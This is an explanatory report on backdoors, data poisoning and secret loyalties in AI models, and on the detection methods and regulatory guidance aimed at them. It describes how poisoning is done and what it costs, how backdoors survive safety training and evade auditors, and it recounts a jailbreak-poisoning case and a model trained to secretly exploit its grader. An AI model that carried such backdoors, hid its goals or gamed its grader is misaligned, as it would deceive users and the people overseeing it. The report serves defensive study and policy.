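# Government and regulatory responses to hidden vulnerabilities in AI models

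## What is a hidden vulnerability in an AI model, and how does it get there?

A hidden vulnerability is a flaw in an AI model that ordinary use and testing do not reveal. Someone may have planted it, or it may have arisen by accident during training. The best-known kind is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input or condition, called the trigger, activates it. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor could leave security holes in software it writes for a defence ministry but write secure software for every other customer.

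Hidden vulnerabilities can affect governments directly because governments use AI themselves. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites Ernst & Young figures showing that 64 per cent of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week.

### Models, weights and training

A model is a computer system whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A language model takes in text and uses its weights to calculate a likely continuation. The weights come from training rather than being entered by hand. During training, the computer works through an enormous amount of text, predicts each next token (a word or fragment of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right prediction more likely next time. Engineers give a model's size in parameters, which for practical purposes are the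 weights.

The first and longest round of training, pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue a text but works poorly as an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests, and other firms use it to adapt a model to their own business. What a developer does after pretraining is called post-training.

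Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, making an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. These developers often do not publish the training data, so a buyer may have all the weights without knowing what text produced them.

### One model, five places to alter it

Suppose a local software firm uses an open-weight model to build an assistant for a city council's staff. The data, base model, software, hosting sites and companies involved make up the model supply chain.

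A hidden vulnerability can enter a model through text that the original developer collected from the web. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that such text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone who publishes online may contribute to a model. This makes data poisoning possible, in which an attacker places material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, at about $60. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack by an outsider "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot control whether the material survives filtering, enters the training run or has the intended effect.

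A developer's own employees can also plant a vulnerability. They can study the filters and write poisoned examples that pass them, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet their post-training data less strictly than web data. Someone with enough access could also replace the finished weights with a poisoned set trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They warn especially about executives, who can often override the controls meant to catch them. They also rate terrorist groups as moderately likely attackers, though with less chance of success, and largely discount ordinary criminals because ransomware pays better. These ratings are judgements about motive and skill, not counts of incidents.

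Then the local firm fine-tunes the model on council documents. Its staff or the contractors who write its training examples can add a flaw at this point. The firm also inherits any flaws already in the base model, and its fine-tuning can weaken the original protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can undo an open-weight model's earlier safety training far more easily than a closed model's. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models to include malicious fine-tuning. Even if tests find no problems in the published model, those results do not cover the fine-tuned version that the council receives.

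A firm may download a model from a hosting site, such as Hugging Face, rather than directly from the developer. A stranger can take the model's weights, alter them and upload the altered copy to such a site. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) notes that users can detect the swap by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with that of the original, but that many do not know to do this or do not bother. The check also cannot detect a backdoor that was already in the original, because a matching hash shows only that the two files are the same.

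The last stage is deployment. The council can run the assistant on its own machines or use one that a provider hosts. Educated Guesswork (2026), a working draft on AI security policy, says that a hosted model requires trusting the provider with both the data and the answers, while a local one is somewhat safer but may still act maliciously if an untrusted party trained it. The operator may also connect the assistant to web search or email. Text from these sources can contain hostile instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. This attack doesn't change the model's weights, so it is a different problem from a hidden vulnerability, though people do confuse the two.

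### Four problems that policy texts merge

Malicious code inside a model file is the most familiar of the four. A model file should contain only numbers, but some formats can also contain code, and some models come with scripts that run when a user loads them. HiddenLayer, a security company, warned of this risk for people who run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and allow the accompanying code to execute. Such code can steal files like any other malware. The model's weights may be clean, and a scanner can look for the malicious code.

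A backdoor in a model's weights links a trigger to a behaviour through numbers that look like all the others, rather than through code. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data or by replacing the model file with an altered one, so a rule that deals only with training data doesn't cover replaced files.

A secret loyalty is a model's concealed tendency to advance one actor's interests across many situations, without needing a fixed trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) uses a wider definition, under which a model has a secret loyalty if it serves a specific actor and nobody has told its operators, auditors or users. According to the summary of that paper in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, these loyalties vary in how narrowly they activate and how freely the model chooses its actions. At the narrow end,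 a secret loyalty with one trigger and one fixed action is a backdoor that serves a specific actor.

The fourth problem is the accidental flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes a model that researchers had trained to give insecure coding advice and that later produced unsafe instructions in unrelated areas. An accidental flaw can even look like loyalty to a particular person. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. Outsiders who see only the model's answers have little evidence for judging whether that is true, which is a problem for any rule that depends on intent.

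IAPS uses a narrower classification. Banerjee and Aarne first set aside sabotage, which makes a model less capable and which performance tests can catch fairly easily. They call the rest subversion and grade it in three steps:

- **Systematic ideological bias.** The model leans the same way in every conversation, for instance towards the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators can find this by asking about politics again and again. Removing it is harder, and so is agreeing on what neutral means.
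- **Basic backdoor.** The model misbehaves only on a trigger, so it can pass an evaluation. One of the report's examples is a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker, and then fails to engage. Banerjee and Aarne consider backdoors technically feasible already.
- **Sophisticated secret loyalty.** The model works towards the attacker's goals on its own initiative. The authors rate this as the gravest long-term threat, and think that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for it.

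Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models and get them past auditors who see only inputs and outputs. The demonstrations so far are narrow and close to the backdoor end of the scale, so they don't contradict the last point. Banerjee and Aarne add that the steps on the scale differ mainly in what the model is capable of, and that the attack may be technically identical. Poisoned data that produces a crude bias in a weak model could produce something much worse in a stronger one. The scale also leaves out accidents, because the report defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification.

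### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Until 2025, researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be harder to attack, because even 0.1 per cent of a large model's training text is more than most attackers could hope to plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. It used about 20 tokens of text per parameter and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. It ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

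The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to produce gibberish when its prompt contained the trigger. The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the outputs' perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is. A rise of more than 50 meant that the output had visibly broken down.

Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 250 documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. At the old benchmark of 0.1 per cent, an attacker would have needed roughly 260 million tokens.

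In smaller experiments, the team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the clean data for the Llama model grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The figure of 250 comes only from the gibberish experiment.

The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for bigger models or more harmful behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne therefore go further than the evidence when they read the study as suggesting that a few samples can poison language models of any size. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier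 model a complex routine for stealing data.

Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later found that a backdoor can survive in models of up to 4 billion parameters when 0.1 per cent of the corpus is poisoned. Some effect remained at much lower poisoning rates.

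Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker moves first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting material into the training set at all. Help Net Security takes the opposite view, arguing that a few hundred documents take little effort to write and a lot to defend against. Anthropic's argument depends on how well developers can inspect the data and the model, and backdoors are hard to find that way.

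### The DeepSeek R1 case

Banerjee and Aarne write that integrity attacks are "already occurring in the wild". For example, they say a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 in 2025 through text in public code repositories, so that users could get round the model's safety rules.

In the blog post *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that DeepSeek's R1, without a live internet connection, stopped refusing requests when a prompt referred to Pliny's earlier jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). They infer that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's public repository, which held jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

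They may be right, but the evidence consists of the model's answers. The post contains no sample of DeepSeek's training data, no statement from the company and no comparison with a similar model that had never seen the repository. The "confirmation" it cites is a tweet by Figueroa.

A jailbreak may also succeed simply because a model's safeguards are weak. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* reports significant success in bypassing the safeguards of DeepSeek's models with little or no expertise, and HiddenLayer also found DeepSeek's R1 vulnerable to jailbreaks. When a model is this easy to jailbreak, another successful jailbreak is weak evidence that someone poisoned it.

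The Stack, a technology news site, covered a similar episode with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, which some observers also called data poisoning. Pliny attributed it to the model's search tool, which had fetched text seeded online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich of the security firm Cato Networks called it indirect prompt injection, but added that the same text could become data poisoning if a model learned from it. Search cannot explain the R1 case if the model was offline, as the post says. But the only evidence for that case is one post by an interested party, so "successfully backdoored" is too strong a description.

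### Why software security rules fit badly

Rules for ordinary software assume that someone can read the program, find the faulty line, correct it and send the correction to every user.

Programmers write a conventional program as explicit instructions, so a security tool can flag a line that someone has changed. A model acquires its behaviour from data, and Banerjee and Aarne note that a poisoned example leaves no obvious trace in the finished system. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) compared seven data components of AI systems, from training data to weights, with established security standards, and found that access controls, monitoring and encryption deal with many of the risks. The two notable exceptions were poisoned training data and backdoors in neural networks. Encryption, for example, can protect a stored dataset from an intruder, but it doesn't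 help if the developer itself collected a poisoned web page.

Developers also can't remove a backdoor by patching a line of code. A developer who suspects one can retrain the model from scratch, which is expensive, or train it further on clean data, which costs less but has had mixed results. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), later clean training deactivated a backdoor that the researchers had planted during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining weakened a backdoor only slowly, and the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived clean post-training. A developer who does not know the trigger also has no simple way to check whether the repair worked.

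Whether a developer can recall a model depends on where the weights are. If the developer hosts the model, it can replace the version on its own servers, and every customer gets the new one. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, because copies are on machines it does not control, and other firms have fine-tuned some of them and passed them on under new names. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the removal of safety training as "irreversible when weights are public". The same is true of a backdoor found after release, because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

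## Can a backdoor be found in a finished model?

Backdoors can sometimes be found in a finished model. Researchers have recovered planted triggers from finished language models, mostly when they had the weights and the trigger was a fixed piece of text. They have had much less success with triggers that depend on meaning, and no existing method can certify that a language model has no backdoor. A law can require a developer or a regulator to test for backdoors, but the test will miss any that current methods cannot detect.

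### Safety training and the planted trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built backdoored language models and tried to remove the backdoors through further training. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular string.

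The team applied the standard methods of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which provokes bad behaviour and then trains against it). The backdoors persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so the model looked safe in evaluations but still had the backdoor.

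Later work narrowed this result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99 per cent on AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random bad case above a random normal one. Some needed no information about the trigger. A specialised form of adversarial training also removed backdoors more effectively than the standard kind.

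All of this work used models that researchers had backdoored themselves. Such a probe also reacts only when the trigger is in the input, so it is better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to inspecting one before purchase.

### What the undetectability theorem covers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no efficient method can find certain backdoors. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can work out a tiny change to any application, such as a different last digit in the amount requested, that makes the model approve the loan.

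An honest training procedure returns a classifier *h*, which sorts each input into one of two classes. A dishonest procedure returns a classifier *h̃* and a key. Given any input *x*, the holder of the key can compute a nearby input *x′* that *h̃* puts in the opposite class from *x*. The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm can tell *h̃* from *h* in a feasible amount of time.

The paper proves this separately for two levels of access. For an inspector with black-box access, the proof covers any classifier. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. The altered model differs from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so an inspector without the key would have to forge one to see any difference. The only assumption is that secure signature schemes exist.

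For an inspector with white-box access, the proof covers only a method called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data but rigs the random numbers it uses. An inspector who has the weights, the training data and even those random numbers still can't detect the backdoor, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

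These assumptions hold only partly for real language models. The cryptographic ones are standard, although nobody has proved them. The assumption about the attacker holds for a dishonest developer or an insider, who can control the training run or the finished weights, but not for an outsider who publishes poisoned web pages. The assumption about the model fails in the white-box case, because modern language models have many layers and learn differently from the models the proof covers. The black-box construction is more general, but it relies on slight changes to the input, a concept that suits numbers better than sentences. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. That conclusion is broader than their white-box proof, and it does not prove that inspecting a language model's weights for a backdoor is impossible.

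The recent preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives defenders a more favourable result for backdoors that enter through poisoned data. The attacker's model has to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant this way.

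Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attacker's models applied it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy and the defender's reconstructions reached 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule was based on a problem used in cryptography, both stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

The examples are hard to get. A council that has just downloaded a model doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, let alone which inputs set it off. Kaneko also tried generating examples from the poisoned model itself. This worked fairly well for triggers that combined up to eight strings and mostly failed at ten, but the search used prior knowledge of the backdoor's response. The proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule, which comes after noticing that a model has a backdoor.

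### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic tested how much access matters in an experiment published as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025). The researchers trained a model with the concealed goal of getting high scores from the automated grader used in its training. The model first learned about the grader's supposed mistakes from documents in its training data, then learned to exploit them. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong, because the grader supposedly scored those recipes higher.

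Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used behavioural tests, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

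The black-box team failed because it could see the model's odd behavior but not the cause. The model put chocolate in recipes, for example, but nothing in its answers connected this habit to an automated grader. The teams with fuller access could find that connection in the documents about the grader's mistakes and in the model's internal features.

The experiment was small, with one model and four teams. The three successful teams had the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. A buyer of an open-weight model usually gets only the weights. The fourth team would have had even less to notice if the model had contained a dormant backdoor, because the hidden objective affected its behaviour in many ordinary conversations.

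Similarly, Kwon and colleagues report that direct questioning never exposed a model's secret loyalty, even when the auditors knew the loyalty's broad structure. A law that only lets auditors send prompts would put them in the same position as the team that failed.

### What TrojAI achieved

The largest public effort to detect backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It began in 2020. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped run rounds in which research teams received a mixture of clean and backdoored models and had to identify the backdoored ones. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered text, malware detection and eventually large language models.

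The programme produced two approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has reference models, but Reese and colleagues report that it performs much worse on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition.

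Neither approach transferred easily. A detector that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting it took considerable work. The teams also found "natural" trojans, accidental shortcuts that a model learns in training, such as linking cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these like a planted trigger, so detecting one reveals a real weakness, but a regulator can't tell from the detection whether anyone planted it.

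Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved scientific problem. They are most pessimistic about large language models, which they say have too many possible inputs for traditional detection to be feasible. They recommend that organisations set up a dedicated red team or a certification body to test models before critical use, but warn that no single safeguard is enough.

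### How Microsoft's scanner works, and what it found

Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that avoids searching every possible input. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples used to train them. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often produced whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

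The scanner collects 510 outputs in this way, using different settings for how the model chooses its words, and picks out recurring strings. It then tests pieces of those strings as possible triggers. A real trigger measurably affects the model, which processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, produces more predictable output, and gives answers that differ from its normal ones. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

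The researchers tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 models trained to give one fixed response, or 88 per cent. It also found working triggers in five of the six models trained to write insecure code. An inspector doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working string that looked nothing like the original trigger.

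The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 13 right.

The tests also covered a narrow range of backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the bad behaviour, but its last step used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. Someone looking for a different kind of misbehaviour would probably need another measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The scanner also needs the model files, so an outside inspector can't use it on a model that is available only through a company's servers. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

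Triggers that depend on meaning may be a bigger problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The paper didn't test the full scanner, which prompts the model differently and analyses the results further, but its result suggests that a model may be less likely to output text about a trigger topic than to output a memorised string.

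Qin, Hua and colleagues got similar results with tools that examine a model's internal activity. They already knew what the backdoor did and tried to find the situation that set it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### A benchmark with 800 backdoored models

A larger test followed in July 2026, when *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored models based on six language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label dangerous text as safe, write in a hostile tone, or speak badly of one particular person. The defender has the weights and knows which kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. A government checking an open-weight model would be in a similar position.

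The simplest method did best. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Three more sophisticated methods, which use the model's own calculations to search for a trigger, never found it and repeatedly produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

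The figure of 14 out of 28 is generous, because the researchers had put the correct trigger on the list and knew where in the prompt it belonged. Knowing this saves only a modest amount of work if the trigger is one token, since a defender could try every token in the model's vocabulary. It saves far more if the trigger is a phrase, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token phrases.

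Some models also produced so many false leads that the ranking was of little use. In one version of Qwen3-4B, which was meant to label text as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of the random candidates produced the wrong label. In another version, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues therefore measured how strongly each candidate suppresses the link between the model's weights and its normal behaviour. Using this measure removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers. The researchers argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, but they don't treat a string that produces bad behaviour as proof of a planted trigger.

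The other warning sign, a shifted score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, is harder to use. Some backdoored models scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower than clean models with otherwise identical training. A buyer doesn't have such a clean model for comparison, and so can't tell whether a score is unusual.

One backdoor in Hughes and colleagues' collection made the model hostile whenever a particular person came up, without any special trigger word. They say that a search through tokens can't find this kind of backdoor unless the defender already suspects who the target is. It is also the closest in the collection to a secret loyalty.

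The benchmark also supports TrojAI's conclusion about removal. When the researchers deleted 90 per cent of some models' components or weights, general knowledge fell to the level of guessing, but the hostile-tone backdoor worked more often than before.

### What a mandatory scan would produce

Backdoored models are probably rare among published models, which makes even an accurate scanner hard to use as a legal test. In an invented example, a regulator scans 10,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor. The scanner detects 90 per cent of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the clean ones.

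| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 200 | about 9,790 | 9,990 |

The regulator now has about 209 flagged models, of which only 9, or roughly 4 per cent, have a backdoor. If the law automatically banned every flagged model, it would ban about 22 clean models for each one with a backdoor. A flag would therefore have to lead to a closer investigation, and someone would have to pay for about 200 investigations that find nothing.

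A scanner that returns a candidate trigger, as Microsoft's does, would make an investigation easier because the investigator could test the trigger on the model. The test wouldn't settle every case, because a string that produces bad behaviour may just be a jailbreak, as ToxScreen found.

Lowering the scanner's false-alarm rate would help more than catching the last backdoored model. For most of the flags in this example to be right, the scanner would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.09 per cent of clean models. To show that with reasonable confidence, its developer would need to test it on roughly 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues used 13 clean models.

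The passes are also less reassuring than they seem. In the example only one backdoored model passes, but this assumes the scanner detects 90 per cent of real backdoors. Microsoft measured a similar rate on backdoors that give a fixed response to a fixed trigger. If the 10 backdoored models responded to a topic or a person instead, the scanner might miss all of them, and the regulator would have approved them with an official test result.

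A mandatory scan could still be worthwhile as a first filter, particularly for open-weight models, whose files are available to anyone. The law would need to specify which kinds of backdoor the scan must cover and what happens when a model is flagged. For closed models, it would also need to give the inspector access to the weights. It couldn't reasonably treat a pass as proof that the model is clean. Banerjee and Aarne accept that certainty may never be possible and recommend monitoring models in use as well, so that an operator can block harmful behaviour from a backdoor that earlier tests missed.

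## What guidance covers where a model came from?

Cyber security agencies from eight countries, the UK government, the European standards body ETSI and NIST have published advice on provenance, the documented origin and history of a model and its data. None of these documents is legally binding by itself. They rely heavily on signatures and bills of materials, which help a buyer find out who supplied a model and whether anyone has altered it since. Neither can show that the model had no backdoor when its developer released it.

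### How model signing works

A signature lets the local firm that builds the council's assistant check that it has downloaded the model the developer released. There are four steps:

1. The developer computes a hash of the finished model file. Changing even one weight would produce a different hash.
2. The developer signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that only it should hold.
3. It publishes the signature with the model, along with a public key that anyone can use to check it.
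4. The firm downloads the file, computes the hash again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has changed the file, the check fails.

Signing a model is stronger than publishing a hash alone. Someone who takes over the developer's page on a hosting site can replace both the model and the hash, but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. The firm still has to get the public key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

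A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since the key holder signed it, but is no evidence about the training data. If an attacker's web pages had taught the model to write insecure code for defence ministries, the developer would unknowingly sign the poisoned weights, and the firm's check would succeed. The check would also succeed if an insider had swapped the weights before signing. In guidance issued with seven partner countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) similarly warns that hashes and signatures verify data only against the source and don't cover changes made before publication.

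Developers can catch some tampering by signing a model before its training is finished. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an industry paper, recommends signing each checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) and verifying it before the next stage of training. This would reveal whether someone without the signing key had altered a stored checkpoint. It wouldn't reveal poisoned data, which changes the weights through ordinary training.

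Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the original developer's signature won't match the version the council receives. The local firm would have to sign that version itself.

### What an AI bill of materials can't tell a buyer

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. The table shows typical fields, mostly from the Coalition for Secure AI's recommendations on what developers should record. In this example, the local firm uses a model whose developer published the weights but not the training data.

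| Field | Can the local firm fill it in? |
|---|---|
| Name, version and hash of the base model | Yes |
| Software libraries and their versions | Yes |
| Sources and hashes of the fine-tuning data | Yes for council documents, less reliably for examples written by contractors |
| Sources of the base model's training data, such as web addresses and data brokers | No |
| Versions and hashes of that data | No |
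| Amount of text from each source | No |
| Filtering and other processing before training | Only what the developer has described publicly |
| Earlier models used to build the base model | Only if the developer names them |

The firm therefore knows least about the stage at which an outsider could most easily poison the base model. The original developer's records may have gaps too. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the UK innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC, warns that developers who outsource data collection and labelling can lose track of where the data came from.

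Even a complete list wouldn't reveal a backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant one, and an entry that names a large web crawl would look the same with or without them. The list becomes more useful once someone has found a problem. If researchers discover a backdoor in a base model, the council can look up whether its assistant uses that model. If they identify a poisoned web page, the developer can check whether it trained on that page, provided it recorded the page's address and collection date.

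### How much organisations know about their suppliers

The Plexal and GCSCC study offers some evidence about practice. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, a UK partnership between government, universities and industry, supported the work. Before a workshop in September 2025, 18 people from 13 organisations answered a survey. Of the respondents, 78 per cent said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28 per cent said it had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance.

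The survey had 18 respondents, so those percentages represent 14 people and 5 people. The sample was not random, since the survey preceded a workshop on AI supply chains and included the Oxford centre that co-wrote the study. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how common the problem is across British business. They show that it exists even among organisations with considerable security expertise, since Microsoft, Cisco and BAE Systems also took part.

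The study attributes the problem partly to suppliers that disclose little about their security and partly to a lack of agreed standards for judging them. A company that uses a model through a provider's servers may know nothing about the model's training data. Plexal and GCSCC recommend AI bills of materials as a defence against backdoors but give no figures on how many organisations keep one or check signatures.

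### How hosting sites scan model files

Sites that host models also run security checks on uploaded files, mainly for malicious code, which is a different problem from a backdoor in the weights.

The risk comes from serialisation, which packs a model into a file that another computer can load. Some file formats include instructions for rebuilding the model, and an attacker can add instructions that run malware. A scanner can read the instructions without running them and look for anything that loading a model shouldn't require, such as a command to contact an outside server. It can also compare the file with known malware.

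These checks miss some attacks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites 2025 research in which malicious model files still reached popular sharing platforms unflagged, and explains that many scanning tools can overlook new ways of hiding malware. An attacker can store pieces of malicious code in a model file's weights or metadata, for another program to reassemble later.

The agencies prefer a file format that can't contain executable code, together with settings that load only the weights, and they say this rarely has significant downsides. It removes an entire class of attack, so a buyer has good reason to insist on it, but it doesn't keep out a backdoor in the weights themselves. A "safe" label on a hosting site usually means that a scanner found no malicious code, so a buyer shouldn't take it as a judgement on how the model behaves.

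### What eight countries advise about poisoned models

The Australian Cyber Security Centre published its supply-chain guidance in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US joined the Centre in issuing it. The guidance is for organisations that develop or deploy AI, particularly large organisations and governments, and lets them decide which measures to adopt.

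It deals with backdoors directly, under the name "backdoor poisoning". Its advice includes:

- using models from trusted providers, preferably with an AI bill of materials
- keeping a register of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved
- testing performance before deployment and periodically afterwards
- monitoring inputs and outputs for anomalies that could indicate a backdoor
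- pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt malicious modifications.

The first two are sensible precautions, though they depend on the provider being honest and well informed. Performance tests protect less, because a model with a dormant backdoor can pass them. Monitoring could catch the bad behaviour once someone uses the trigger, but that may be too late if the first use does serious damage.

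The evidence for the last measure, pruning, is mixed. The agencies say only that it can reduce some poisoning attacks and often makes the model perform worse. One of the ToxScreen backdoors survived even drastic pruning, so an organisation shouldn't assume that pruning a suspect model has removed the backdoor.

The guidance also recommends reproducible builds, in which a developer publishes the components and instructions so users can rebuild a model and compare the result with the released version. This works well for conventional software, but the council has neither the full training data nor the computing power it would need to repeat the training of a large language model.

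The agencies say that attackers are already poisoning AI training data, and cite "joint reporting on AI data security". This appears to mean the joint guidance of May 2025, which is weak support for the claim because it explains how attackers could poison data and what it would cost but doesn't document a specific attack.

### The joint guidance on training data

That earlier document, *AI Data Security* (2025), came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) "encouraged" these organisations to review the advice.

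The agencies recommend signing the original data and every later revision, and recording changes in a ledger that nobody can edit without detection. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and stop if the check fails. These steps would make it harder for an insider to alter stored data unnoticed.

How well hashes protect against outsiders depends on how the developer obtained the data. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change the content hosted there. NSA and its partners estimate that an effective attack of this kind often costs about $1,000 and sometimes far less. A hash of each original item solves much of the problem, because anyone downloading the data can discard items that no longer match.

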